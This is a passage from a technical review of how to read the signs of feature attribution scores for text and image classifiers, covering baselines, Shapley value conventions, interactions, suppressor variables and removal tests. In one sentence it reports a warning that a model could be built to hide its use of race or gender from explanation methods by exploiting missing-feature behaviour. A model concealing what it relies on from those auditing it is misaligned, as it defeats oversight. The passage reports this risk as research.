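| Mask tokens | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

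Sinha Roy and Kundu recommend the mask token as the baseline because, for longer texts, it gives a score close to the recommended zero and padding doesn't. Neither token gives a score close to zero for very short texts.

Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, reached a different conclusion. They used a model based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. The zero vector gave the outputs closest to zero at most text lengths. The mask token's output was steady but further from zero, while padding and the average embedding gave high outputs for long texts. So no replacement is neutral for every model, and the baseline's output has to be checked for each model and text length.

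Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study what happens when masking pushes predictions towards one class, a problem known as missingness bias. In one of their examples, a model correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but changes its prediction to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the picture, even though the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias by comparing the share of inputs that the model assigns to each class with and without masking:

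$$\text{bias} = \sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

where $p_k$ is the share of full inputs that get class *k* and $q_k$ is the share of masked inputs that do. If a classifier labels 50% of full reviews positive but 80% of masked ones, the bias is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.19. Without a shift it would be 0.

A bias like this can change the sign of a score. Suppose every mask token adds 0.3 to the logit for "positive", and a mildly favourable word adds 0.2. Replacing the word with a mask token raises the logit by 0.1, so the word's removal effect is −0.1. A word that adds nothing would get −0.3.

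Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias with a small linear layer on top of the model's outputs, trained to give masked inputs the class that the model predicts for the full input. They tested it on images, tables and medical exam questions. For the questions, they used the language model Llama-3.1-8B and replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS". On brain scans, the correction improved how well LIME and SHAP ranked the features, but this doesn't show whether the signs of the scores improved. The scores also describe the corrected model instead of the original.

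### Inputs unlike the training data

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example of why unfamiliar replacements are a problem. Suppose someone trains BERT on a sentiment dictionary to classify single words. Removing a word means replacing it with a mask token, so the word's score is the output for that word minus the output for the mask token. But the dictionary contains no mask token, so the training data don't determine the output for it, which depends largely on factors such as the random seed.

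The mask token's logit could change the sign of a word's score. Suppose two training runs both give "fine" a logit of +0.2, but the mask token gets −0.4 in the first run and +0.4 in the second. Compared with the mask token, "fine" scores +0.6 in the first run and −0.2 in the second, even though its own logit is the same in both.

Hase and colleagues compared several ways of removing tokens. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, with ten seeds for each combination. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the drop in accuracy. All methods removed the same tokens, so a larger drop suggests that the method itself disrupted the model. Using mask tokens and hiding tokens from attention reduced accuracy the least. On film reviews, the zero vector reduced BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the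 mask token did, and deletion reduced RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than hiding tokens from attention did.

Their solution is to add a copy of each training text with the same label but most of the tokens removed, so that the classifier learns to handle missing tokens. This improved accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points. It also nearly eliminated the differences between replacement methods.

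Retraining doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier, because it produces a different model. Hase and colleagues also accept that when a trained model's confidence drops after a replacement, the replacement caused the drop. They object that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data, and the drop partly reflects something else.

### Studies that change only the baseline

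Aghababaei and colleagues kept the model fixed and ran IG on tweets, film reviews and personal stories with four baselines: the zero vector, mask tokens, padding and the average embedding. They tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring words, or keeping only those words, and measuring the change in output. The four baselines performed almost equally well, although the mask token was consistently slightly worse.

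However, the tests ranked words by the absolute values of their scores, so the results would have been the same even if changing the baseline had reversed every sign. The study shows that the baselines were about equally good at finding influential words, but not that they agreed on the direction of influence. When displaying scores to readers, Aghababaei and colleagues also set a word's score to zero if its sign didn't match the text's overall rating, which would hide many sign changes.

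Nelson compared the baseline that keeps the species with an all-zero baseline. In preliminary runs, the scores from the all-zero baseline had a sum much further from the total that completeness requires, so their signs may be less reliable with the same number of steps. Nelson didn't report how many signs changed.

*OperatorSHAP* (2026) studies networks that solve physical equations and compares two baselines, zero and each sample's average. The choice made no meaningful difference to how well the scores predicted the model's behaviour. The paper still advises reporting the baseline because "different baselines answer different questions" and their results need not be correlated. Two sets of scores can each pass a test against their own baseline and still give the same word opposite signs.

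### Two ways to fill in the missing words

Shapley values need an output for every subset of the words, so something has to replace the missing ones. One convention fills them in without regard to the words that remain. It may use a fixed replacement, as Chen and Guo do, or draw the missing words from other texts at random and average the outputs. The results are called interventional Shapley values. The other convention draws the missing words only from texts that contain the remaining ones, which gives conditional Shapley values. For a set *S* of words that are present, the outputs are

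$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

where $x_S$ holds the words present, *X* is a random text and $X_{\bar S}$ is the part of it that fills the gaps. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two conventions agree only if the features are independent, which words are not.

They can even give opposite signs. Suppose half of all reviews contain the phrase "tour de force" and the rest contain neither "tour" nor "force". An invented classifier adds 1 for "tour" and subtracts 0.5 for "force". Its output is 0.5 for reviews with the phrase and 0 for the others, an average of 0.25. These are the scores for a review with the phrase:

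| How missing words are filled in | "tour" | "force" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always absent | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| From any review (interventional) | +0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| From reviews that match the words present (conditional) | +0.125 | +0.125 | 0.25 |

Under the interventional convention, putting "force" into a random review gives an average output of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is 0.25 below the overall average. If "tour" is already in place, adding "force" lowers the average output from 0.75 to 0.5, again by 0.25. The score is therefore −0.25.

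Under the conditional convention, a review that contains "force" must also contain "tour", so knowing that "force" is present raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5. If "tour" is already known, adding "force" leaves the output at 0.5. The score for "force" is the average of these two changes, +0.25 and 0, which is +0.125. The two sets of scores have the same total, so the difference in sign comes entirely from how the missing words are filled in.

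A word that the model ignores can also get a nonzero score. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses an example with two features that are always equal and a model that returns the first. The equivalent in the example above is to set the weight of "force" to 0. Its interventional score is then 0, but its conditional score is +0.25 in a review that contains the phrase and −0.25, for the word's absence, in a review that doesn't.

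### Unnatural inputs or credit for correlation

Janzing and colleagues argue that conditional values are the wrong way to explain a model, because a model's inputs cause its output regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world. They say that to measure an input's influence, one should set it to its actual value and let the other inputs vary as they normally do, without adjusting them to match. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional values and used this interventional calculation as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues consider it the correct definition.

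The main objection is that interventional scores depend on inputs that never occur, such as a review with "force" but not "tour". Consider a second classifier that adds 0.25 for each word. It gives every real review the same output as the first, 0.5 or 0. Its interventional score for "force" is +0.125, while the first classifier's is −0.25. The two classifiers differ only on texts that never occur, but that difference changes the sign of the interventional score. The conditional score is +0.125 for both. The objection matters less if someone might edit the text. Deleting "tour" from a review lowers the first classifier's output to −0.5, and the interventional score takes such edited texts into account.

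Unnatural inputs also make deception possible. Sridhar and colleagues warn that someone could build a model that hides its use of race or gender by exploiting how the model behaves when features are missing.

Researchers also disagree about whether giving a feature credit for correlation is a fault. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate and notes that some researchers welcome such credit, because a feature can carry information about others. Using health data from 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it is correlated with the features in the model. This could help reveal that a lender's model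 uses other features as a stand-in for one the lender deliberately excluded, although checking the correlations directly could also reveal it.

Chen and colleagues also tested both conventions on the two uses they distinguish. For loan applicants, they replaced up to ten features with their averages, in order of Shapley value. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ordered the features by interventional scores. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score equals the change that this replacement makes. For biology, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by the average size of their conditional scores found more of the 40 than ranking by interventional scores, because conditional scores spread credit to correlated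 genes that the model left out.

For text, conditional values require a language model to propose the missing words, so the scores partly reflect the model's guesses. If the model usually fills the gap in "The acting was ___" with "great", "good" may get a minus because it is compared with stronger praise. Hase and colleagues tested this kind of replacement for accuracy, using words proposed by BERT, and it was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method. One possible reason is that the proposed words, even if they read naturally, carried misleading content of their own.

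## Whether a negative score means the token opposes the predicted class

Even with the target and the baseline settled, reading a negative score as evidence against the class takes three inferences, each with its own conditions. The first is that the token lowered the output, the second is that removing it would therefore raise the output, and the third is that, because the classifier is accurate, the token is evidence against the class. Ribeiro and colleagues made all three at once when they read "no fatigue" as evidence against flu.

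### When every step holds

Suppose "dull" appears in 5% of favourable film reviews and 20% of unfavourable ones, and that within each group every word appears independently of the others. The best possible classifier then calculates the log-odds of "favourable" by adding up one term per word, a method called naive Bayes. "Dull" contributes ln(0.05/0.20) = −1.39 when it is present and ln(0.95/0.80) = +0.17 when it is missing, so its score relative to the same text without it is −1.39 − 0.17 = −1.56.

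Here every step of the inference holds. Deleting "dull" raises the log-odds by 1.56, and the word is four times as common in unfavourable reviews as in favourable ones. Removal, integrated gradients (IG) and Shapley values all give the same number.

The example depends on four conditions. First, the score explains the log-odds rather than a single logit, because a logit can rise while the class's probability falls. Second, the baseline is the word's absence, which is also what deletion produces. When the baseline was an average review instead, the "but" in "slow but great" had a positive score even though deleting it would have raised the output. Third, the effect of "dull" doesn't depend on the other words. Fourth, words appear independently of one another within each class. Anyone computing scores can ensure the first two conditions. The third depends on the classifier and the fourth on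 the language, and ordinary sentences violate both.

### "Good" in "not good"

An invented classifier gives four short texts the following scores. The score for "negative" is the positivity with its sign reversed.

| Text | Positivity | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | +2 | −2 |
| "not" | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| "not good" | −2 | +2 |

The classifier labels "not good" as "negative". A word's Shapley value for that label is its average effect on the score over both orders of adding the words. "Good" changes the score for "negative" by −2 if it is added first and by +1.5 if it is added after "not", an average of −0.25. "Not" changes it by +0.5 if it is added first and by +4 if it is added second, an average of +2.25. The two averages add up to 2, the total change from adding both words.

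In this text "good" is part of the complaint, and deleting it leaves "not" and lowers the score for "negative" from 2 to 0.5. A reader who takes the −0.25 as opposition would expect the score to rise. The mistake is easy to miss because "good" is positive on its own, and the classifier treats it that way when it appears alone, so a minus on it looks right in an explanation of a negative label.

The cause is the way the Shapley value shares out interactions. Any function of which words are present can be written as a sum of contributions *m*(*T*), one for each group of words *T*, where *m*(*T*) is what the group adds beyond its smaller subgroups. A token's removal effect and its Shapley value are then

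$$r_i = \sum_{T \ni i} m(T), \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}$$

In the example, "good" contributes −2, "not" contributes +0.5, and the pair contributes +3.5. Deleting "good" removes its own −2 and the pair's +3.5, so its deletion score is +1.5. Its Shapley value is −0.25, because it includes the full −2 but only half of the +3.5. The two scores have opposite signs whenever the pair contributes between +2 and +4, and both are negative below that range and positive above it.

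The formulas also give a weaker condition for the sign to be reliable. If every group that contains the token has a contribution of the same sign, the Shapley value and the removal effect share that sign. Words that reinforce each other therefore don't make the sign unreliable, but negation and redundancy, as in "superb flawless", can.

Chen and Guo proved that a word that never lowers the output can't have a negative Shapley value, so a word with a negative value must lower the output in at least one context. For "good", that context is the empty text. In their example about strong quarterly earnings, "for this quarter" scores −0.02 against "for this year". The theorem implies only that using "for this quarter" instead of "for this year" lowered the rating in at least one of the four possible combinations of the other phrases, but not necessarily in the combination that appears in the actual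 sentence.

IG lacks even this guarantee. Suppose a logit is $a + b + 6ab(a-b)$, where *a* and *b* are each 1 if a particular word is present and 0 if it is missing. The last term is zero for every actual text, so adding either word always raises the logit by 1. But along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope for the second word is $1 - 6\alpha^2$, which averages −1, so IG scores the first word +3 and the second −1. Chen and Guo chose Shapley values over IG partly because IG needs continuous inputs, and turning words into embeddings may not preserve how the words compare.

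A harsher criticism of Shapley values is that they can give non-zero scores to features that are irrelevant to the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows this, calling a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. A small example of the same kind is a classifier that outputs 1, for "negative", unless a review contains "good" without "not". For "not good", the word "not" guarantees the output by itself, so "good" is irrelevant. If the four possible texts are equally common, their average output is 0.75, and the Shapley values are +0.375 for "not" and −0.125 for "good", even though deleting "good" would not change the output.

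A follow-up, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), reports the defence that attribution and relevance are different measures. It responds that early work on Shapley values for classifiers claimed that any feature with "no influence" would score 0, without defining influence. That claim is true only if "no influence" means that a word never affects the output in any text. Someone looking at a single prediction is more likely to mean that the word doesn't affect the output in this text.

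### What interaction scores add

The problem comes from dividing joint effects among single words, so one remedy is to report those effects separately. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) does this with SHAP interaction values, which split each pair's interaction equally between two entries and give each feature a separate main effect. For "not good" and the class "negative", the main effects are −2 for "good" and +0.5 for "not", and the pair's two entries are +1.75 each. The reader can see that "good" counts against the class by itself but the combination counts for it.

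*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) proposes testing a model by checking whether negation appears as an interaction between the negating word and the sentiment word. If it doesn't, "the network needs fixing". *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) instead scores a group of words together by putting them into the baseline text and measuring how much the output changes. "Not good" then gets +2 and "good" gets −2. Both signs describe the words in isolation, regardless of what surrounds them in the actual text.

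In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) apply IG twice to neural networks. Because a token's IG score is a function of the input, a second application can measure how much every other token contributed to that score. They tested this method, Integrated Hessians, on "this movie was not bad" with two sentiment classifiers. DistilBERT, a transformer, labelled the sentence positive with 98.2% confidence. In that model, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, although "bad" itself had a negative score. A simpler convolutional network labelled the sentence negative with 97.6% confidence, and its main interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In another review, "painfully" had a large positive interaction with "funny".

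Main effects from this method need careful interpretation, though, because they can include part of an interaction. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) points out that this happens when IG or Shapley values are applied to their own output. If the score for "negative" varies as $-2a + 0.5b + 3.5ab$ between the four texts, with *a* for "good" and *b* for "not", Integrated Hessians gives "good" a main effect of −1.125 and "not" +1.375. The pair gets +1.75 in total, half of its original 3.5, because the other half is added to the single words. With a stronger interaction, the main effect of "good" could become positive.

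A negative interaction score means that two words together add less than the sum of their separate effects, not that they oppose the predicted class. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares several interaction measures on a rave review of *Satya* that a model rates as positive with a probability of 0.994. Of the 15 largest scores from the Shapley-Taylor index, 11 are negative, including those for "remember" with "blown" and "completely" with "away". One would expect negative interactions when a review has several enthusiastic words and the probability can't exceed 1. The paper's own index puts six single words among its top 15, while the Shapley-Taylor list contains only pairs. The two lists share six pairs, and the signs agree on all six.

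The number of pairwise scores grows quickly with text length, and a text of 30 tokens already has 435. Pairs also can't fully describe a phrase like "not very bad", in which three words interact. Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampling method for Shapley interactions would need about 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each. Their own method scales better, but a person still has to interpret the many scores it produces.

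### Evidence about the label

The last step in the chain, from the classifier's output to the true label, can fail even when the others hold exactly. Suppose half of all reviewers are effusive and use exclamation marks, whatever they think of the film, and the other half never do. Among effusive reviewers, "great" appears in 90% of favourable reviews and 60% of unfavourable ones. Among the rest, it appears in 40% and 10%. With equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews, the correct probabilities of "favourable" are these:

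| | Without "!" | With "!" |
|---|---|---|
| Without "great" | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| With "great" | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In log-odds, exclamation marks lower the output by 0.98 in both rows, so the two features don't interact. A classifier that has learned these probabilities scores exclamation marks at −0.98 relative to a text without them, and deleting them raises the log-odds by the same amount. But exclamation marks are equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews, so on their own they don't indicate whether a review is favourable.

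They are suppressor variables, like the second feature in Gjølbye and colleagues' example. That feature held only the disturbance, which the model had to subtract from the first feature. With a signal of +1 and a disturbance of +3, the scores were +4 and −3. If the disturbance is −3 instead, the inputs are −2 and −3 and the scores become −2 and +3, but the output is still 1. The only feature that carries the signal now has a negative score, and the noise appears to support the prediction.

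Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, generalise this example, which goes back to a 2014 analysis of linear models by Haufe and colleagues. Both features contain noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of *c*, and only the first contains the signal. The weights of the best linear classifier have the ratio

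$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

If the noise is uncorrelated, the second, uninformative feature gets no weight. If the noise correlation *c* is 0.8 and the first feature is three times as noisy as the second, the uninformative feature gets a weight 2.4 times as large as the informative one, with the opposite sign. Ignoring small scores therefore wouldn't filter it out.

Wilming and colleagues show that LIME, IG, and both interventional and conditional Shapley values give the second feature a non-zero score when the noise is correlated. Conditional Shapley values do so even though they take the correlation into account, and the score they give depends partly on the value of the other feature. The methods that give the second feature a score of exactly zero use statistics of the data as well as the model. One of them measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output.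 This covariance is also zero for the exclamation marks, since the average predicted probability is 0.5 both with and without them.

Haufe and colleagues formalize this as a requirement called the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives non-zero scores only to features that are associated with the true label. They argue that people rely on it whenever they use scores to check a model against expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries or choose what to change in the world. A doctor who sees a negative score for a patient's age might reject a good model that uses age only as a correction. Similarly, a hiring model may put weight on gender to remove gender's influence from other features.

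The usual tests of attribution methods don't catch this. They remove the features with the highest scores and check whether the model gets worse. Removing the disturbance feature does make the model worse, because it can no longer subtract the noise, so a method that highlighted the feature passes. To avoid this problem, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested methods on artificial data for which the informative features were known, and many popular ones did poorly.

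It is less clear how much this matters for real text. Wilming and colleagues studied a linear problem with two features, and they don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the label. Exclamation marks could be slightly more common in favourable reviews and still get a negative score, but there is no agreed "correct" score for such a case.

### Describing the model or the data

Defenders of attribution reply that the scores are meant to describe the model, not the data. Janzing and colleagues define the task as dividing up the output for one input. Chen and colleagues accept that some users want to learn about the world, but consider being true to the model "the best choice for most applications of explainable AI". On this view, the −0.98 for exclamation marks is correct, because the classifier does lower its output when they are present and a score of zero would hide that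 effect.

The minus sign is also correct about the data in one sense. Among reviews that contain "great", 80% of those without exclamation marks are favourable, compared with 60% of those with them. Exclamation marks are therefore evidence against the favourable class when "great" is present. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge this conditional dependence and note that it makes suppressors useful for prediction. So "evidence against" is defensible if it means evidence in combination with the rest of the text, but wrong if it means that exclamation marks are a sign of a bad film, which is how readers would naturally interpret a single red word.

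The scores can therefore be defended as a description of the model, but people also use them to draw conclusions about patients or films. Haufe and colleagues object to that use, and anyone who defends the scores this way accepts that such conclusions need other evidence. The defense also doesn't establish whether the scores describe the model well enough to predict what it would do with a slightly different input.

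### Small changes and an impossibility theorem

For a feature that is a quantity, such as income or a word count, a score can be positive even though a small increase in the feature would lower the output. This can happen even without interactions between features. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses the model $g(x) = x_1 - x_2^2$ and a person whose second feature is 4, which contributes −16 to the output. If the population's values for that feature are spread evenly between 2 and 5, their squares average 13 and the Shapley value is −3. If they are spread evenly between 2 and 8, their squares average 28 and the Shapley value is +12. The slope at 4 is −8 in both cases, so a small increase in the feature lowers the output. The positive score means only that a value of 4 gives a higher output than the average over the second population.

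In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove how general this problem is. They consider questions about how the model behaves when one feature moves within a small interval around its actual value. For example, a loan applicant wants to know whether the model's output rises or falls as income increases, and someone checking whether an image classifier relies on a watermark wants to know whether changing the watermark changes the output at all.

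The theorem applies to any attribution method that satisfies completeness and is linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and IG meet both requirements. The other main assumption is that the model could be any piecewise linear function (one made of straight segments), which networks with ReLU activations can represent.

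A user who sees only the scores then has to choose between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature nearby and that it falls. Call the test's chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis its specificity, and its chance of correctly rejecting it its sensitivity. For every possible test,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Rejecting the first hypothesis at random 30% of the time gives a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. By the theorem, no way of reading the scores can guarantee better results than this kind of random guessing.

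A negative score doesn't determine whether slightly more of the feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose a model has one feature, and its output is 0 at the baseline, where the feature is 0, and −2 at the input, where the feature is 1. Completeness then forces a score of −2. In one such model, the output falls to −2.1 when the feature reaches 0.9, then rises with a slope of +1. In another, it falls to −1.9 at 0.9, then keeps falling with a slope of −1. Slightly more of the feature therefore raises the output in the first model and lowers it in the second. The output can vary in any way within a small interval around the input without changing the score, as long as the baseline lies outside the interval and changes elsewhere compensate.

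Because scores are constructed this way, a score near zero does not show that the output is insensitive to small changes in the feature. The score can be zero because rises and falls in the output between baseline and input cancel, even if a small change in the feature would change the output sharply. A feature can also have a large score when small changes to it have no effect, for example because the output has levelled off.

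The theorem is about worst cases. For every model that a test gets right, there is an equally simple one that it gets wrong, but trained models might mostly be ones it gets right. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on real data, including a wine-quality dataset and the CIFAR-10 images. On each dataset they trained a neural network to high accuracy many times, computed SHAP and IG scores, and compared them with the network's actual behaviour near the input. In one task they used the scores to infer whether the output was rising or falling with a given feature, and in the other, whether it varied with the feature at all. The results were close to random guessing. Some tests were right more than half the time, but only because one of the two answers was more common.

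The theorem shows that satisfying a small set of reasonable requirements, as SHAP and IG do, isn't enough for an attribution method to reveal how the model responds to small changes. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly present it as proof that no method can satisfy all of these requirements at once, which would make disagreement between methods unavoidable.

### From continuous features to deleted words

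Words can't be varied by small amounts, so the question for text is usually how deleting one changes the model's output. The theorem's construction doesn't apply to a text of one word, because the word is either present or missing. By completeness, the word's score equals the effect of removing it, provided that the baseline is the text without it.

With three or more words, a similar result comes back through interactions. Two invented classifiers give these logits to a three-word text and its fragments:

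| Words present | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | −3 |
| Second only | 1 | 3 |
| Third only | 1 | 3 |
| Any two | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 3 |

Deleting any one word lowers the logit from 3 to 2 in both classifiers. Every word in A has a Shapley value of +1, but in B the first word has −1 and the others have +2 each. The logits of single words on their own affect Shapley values but not the effect of deleting one word from the full text. Adjusting those logits can therefore produce any list of Shapley values with the right total, whatever the deletion effects are. Without some knowledge of the classifier, one cannot infer from a negative Shapley value what deleting the word would do to the logit.

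People know something about classifiers, and few would expect one to behave like B, so the strength of the argument depends on what one assumes about the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask when an explanation narrows down what the model could be, beyond what its prediction already reveals. SHAP scores do this for shallow decision trees, but not for decision trees in general. A tree of depth three can't have interactions among more than three features, so this result fits the pattern in "not good", where a score is more informative when there are fewer interactions. Their study concerns tabular data. They suggest that developers publish guarantees about a model's simplicity or stability along with its explanations.

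The experiments by Bilodeau et al. don't settle whether a negative score means a text token opposes the predicted class, because they made small changes to numbers and pixels and did not delete words. A comparison in BERT by You et al. comes closer. On short film reviews, it found almost no correlation between integrated gradients (IG) scores and the effects of removing words, although the way You et al. rescaled the scores may have reversed some signs.

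In Chen and colleagues' loan experiment, interventional Shapley values were a good guide to lowering the predicted risk of default. The model was linear in log-odds, and each change replaced a feature with its average, which is the change the score measures. This result is compatible with the theorem, which concerns small changes and more flexible models. The experiment supports using the sign of a SHAP score to predict the effect of replacing a feature with its baseline when interactions are weak, but not the effect of a small change to a feature in a complex model.

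Chen and Guo argue more broadly that if a method gives sensible results wherever people have clear expectations, such as a positive score for a word that always helps, it deserves more trust in complicated cases too. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem directly challenges that extrapolation. It shows that linearity, which guarantees sensible scores when a model is a sum of separate parts, doesn't guarantee them for other models.

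### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' alternative is to decide on the question first and then run the model on the inputs that answer it. To find out whether the output depends on a feature near its actual value, one can evaluate the model at *n* points in the interval and see whether the output varies. Suppose the output can't change faster than a rate *L*, the interval extends δ to each side, and only variation of size ε or more matters. They prove that there is a test with a specificity of 1 and

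$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

When *L* = δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, ten runs of the model detect such a dependence 89% of the time, and twenty runs detect it 99% of the time.

For a word, it is simpler to remove it and run the classifier again. Removing "good" from "not good" lowers the score for "negative" from 2 to 0.5, and removing "not" instead lowers it to −2. The choice of replacement still matters, because a classifier may respond to the gap or mask token itself, but the reader at least knows which two texts are being compared.

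Changing the label can take several edits at once, so the effects of removing single tokens may not be enough to show what would change it. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) contrasts SHAP with counterfactual explanations, which look for an altered input with a different prediction. Such explanations list the features to change but don't by themselves give each one a score. For "not good", deleting "not" makes the label positive, but deleting "good" doesn't.

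Running the classifier, however many times, would only confirm that exclamation marks lower its output. We would have to count them in labelled reviews to find that they are equally common in both classes.

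## Experiments on what negatively scored features contain

A negative score can fall on a token that the model practically ignores, in which case the minus sign is little more than noise. It can also fall on a token that opposes the class, so that removing the token would help the class. Or it can fall on a token that the model uses for several classes, like "software" in the takeover report, which raised the logits of both business and technology. The last two cases can overlap, since "software" also lowered the probability of business. Most of the relevant experiments use artificial tasks, pictures or sound, and few use transformer text classifiers.

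### Logic tasks with known relevant inputs

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, trained two-layer transformers and small convolutional networks on 21 logic tasks, where it is possible to work out exactly which inputs matter. In a typical task, each input is 1 (true) or −1 (false). Some inputs feed an AND gate, some an OR gate and some an XOR gate, which is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. A final gate combines the results into one output, and the remaining inputs have no effect on it. Schwenke and Atzmueller mainly analysed the networks that made no mistakes, which were about 75% of the total.

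They then computed scores with 14 methods and handled negative scores in three ways: keeping them, setting them to zero, or taking their absolute values. To choose among these for each method, they counted the samples in which at least one needed input scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. An input is needed if it belongs to a smallest set of inputs that determines the output. For example, if an AND gate has one true and one false input, the false input alone makes the output false, so only that input is needed.

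| Method | Reading with the fewest errors | Samples with an error under that reading |
|---|---|---|
| IG | Absolute value | 26% |
| DeepLIFT | Cut to zero | 32% |
| KernelSHAP | Cut to zero | 45% |
| Attention | As given | 48% |

Taking absolute values removed some of IG's errors, which can happen only if a needed input has a negative score at least as large in magnitude as the score of every irrelevant input. Some of IG's large negative scores therefore fell on inputs that determined the output, so treating those inputs as irrelevant would be a mistake.

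The success of cutting negative scores to zero is weaker evidence, because the criterion favours it. If a needed input scores −0.3 and an irrelevant one −0.1, the original scores count as an error, but cutting makes both 0 and removes the error. Cutting never creates a new error of this kind, so it can't do worse than leaving the scores as they are. It did beat absolute values for DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP, so these methods sometimes gave irrelevant inputs larger negative scores than needed ones. Attention weights are never negative, so all three readings are the same for them.

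The criterion also ignores whether an input supports or opposes the output. When an AND gate has one true and one false input, the true input favours the opposite output, so a negative score for it would be reasonable. But the false input alone determines the output, so the criterion doesn't check the true input's score. The study therefore shows whether a method separates relevant from irrelevant inputs, but not whether a negative score means that an input opposes the output.

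### Removing pixels and retraining

Cai and colleagues, whose softmax theorem explains one source of negative scores, also studied a test called remove and retrain (ROAR). Researchers score every pixel in every picture, remove the highest-scoring ones, and train a new network on what is left. If the scores identified the important pixels, the new network should do badly. Retraining is meant to ensure that accuracy drops because information is missing, not because the network is reacting to gaps it never saw in training.

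Earlier work had found that many popular methods did no better than random removal on this test. Cai and colleagues repeated it with IG on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two sets of small photographs, removing 90% of the pixels. They also tried the reverse, removing the lowest-scoring 90% and keeping the top tenth. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Pictures | Nothing removed | Random 90% removed | Highest 90% removed | Lowest 90% removed |
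|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0 | 78.6 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR10 | 94.4 | 63.3 | 79.5 | 83.9 |
| STL10 | 80.9 | 60.2 | 60.7 | 72.0 |

Removing the highest-scoring pixels leaves the lowest-scoring tenth, which includes the most negative pixels. A new network recognised 97% of the digits from these pixels alone, far more than from a random tenth.

Cai and colleagues attribute this to evidence that classes share. In their example pictures, the negatively scored pixels of a 7 form a 1, and those of a 9 form a 4. They use "secondary evidence" to mean features that are informative about one class but more informative about another, and they prove that removing the highest-scoring features makes secondary evidence more informative than before.

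Removing the highest-scoring pixels can make a feature more informative about a class it counts against, as an invented example shows. A dataset has ten pictures of each of ten animals, and stripes appear in all ten zebra pictures, eight of the tiger pictures and no others. Suppose the classifier treats stripes mainly as evidence for "zebra", so they score positive in zebra pictures and negative in tiger pictures. Removing the highest-scoring pixels then erases the stripes from the zebras but not from the tigers. Only 8 of the 18 striped pictures showed tigers before the removal, but all 8 that remain striped do. The mutual information between stripes and the label "tiger", a measure of how much one reveals about the other, rises from 0.15 to 0.33 bits.

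The example also shows a weakness of the test. The extra information comes from the removal itself, which treats the same stripes differently depending on the class being explained, so a new network can partly infer the label from the edits. In text, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) criticises an earlier retraining test for leaking the true label, and *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) gives such leakage as the reason RoBERTa's performance rose in one case after IG's top two tokens were masked. High accuracy after removal therefore shows that the remaining pixels are useful to a new network, but not how the original network used them.

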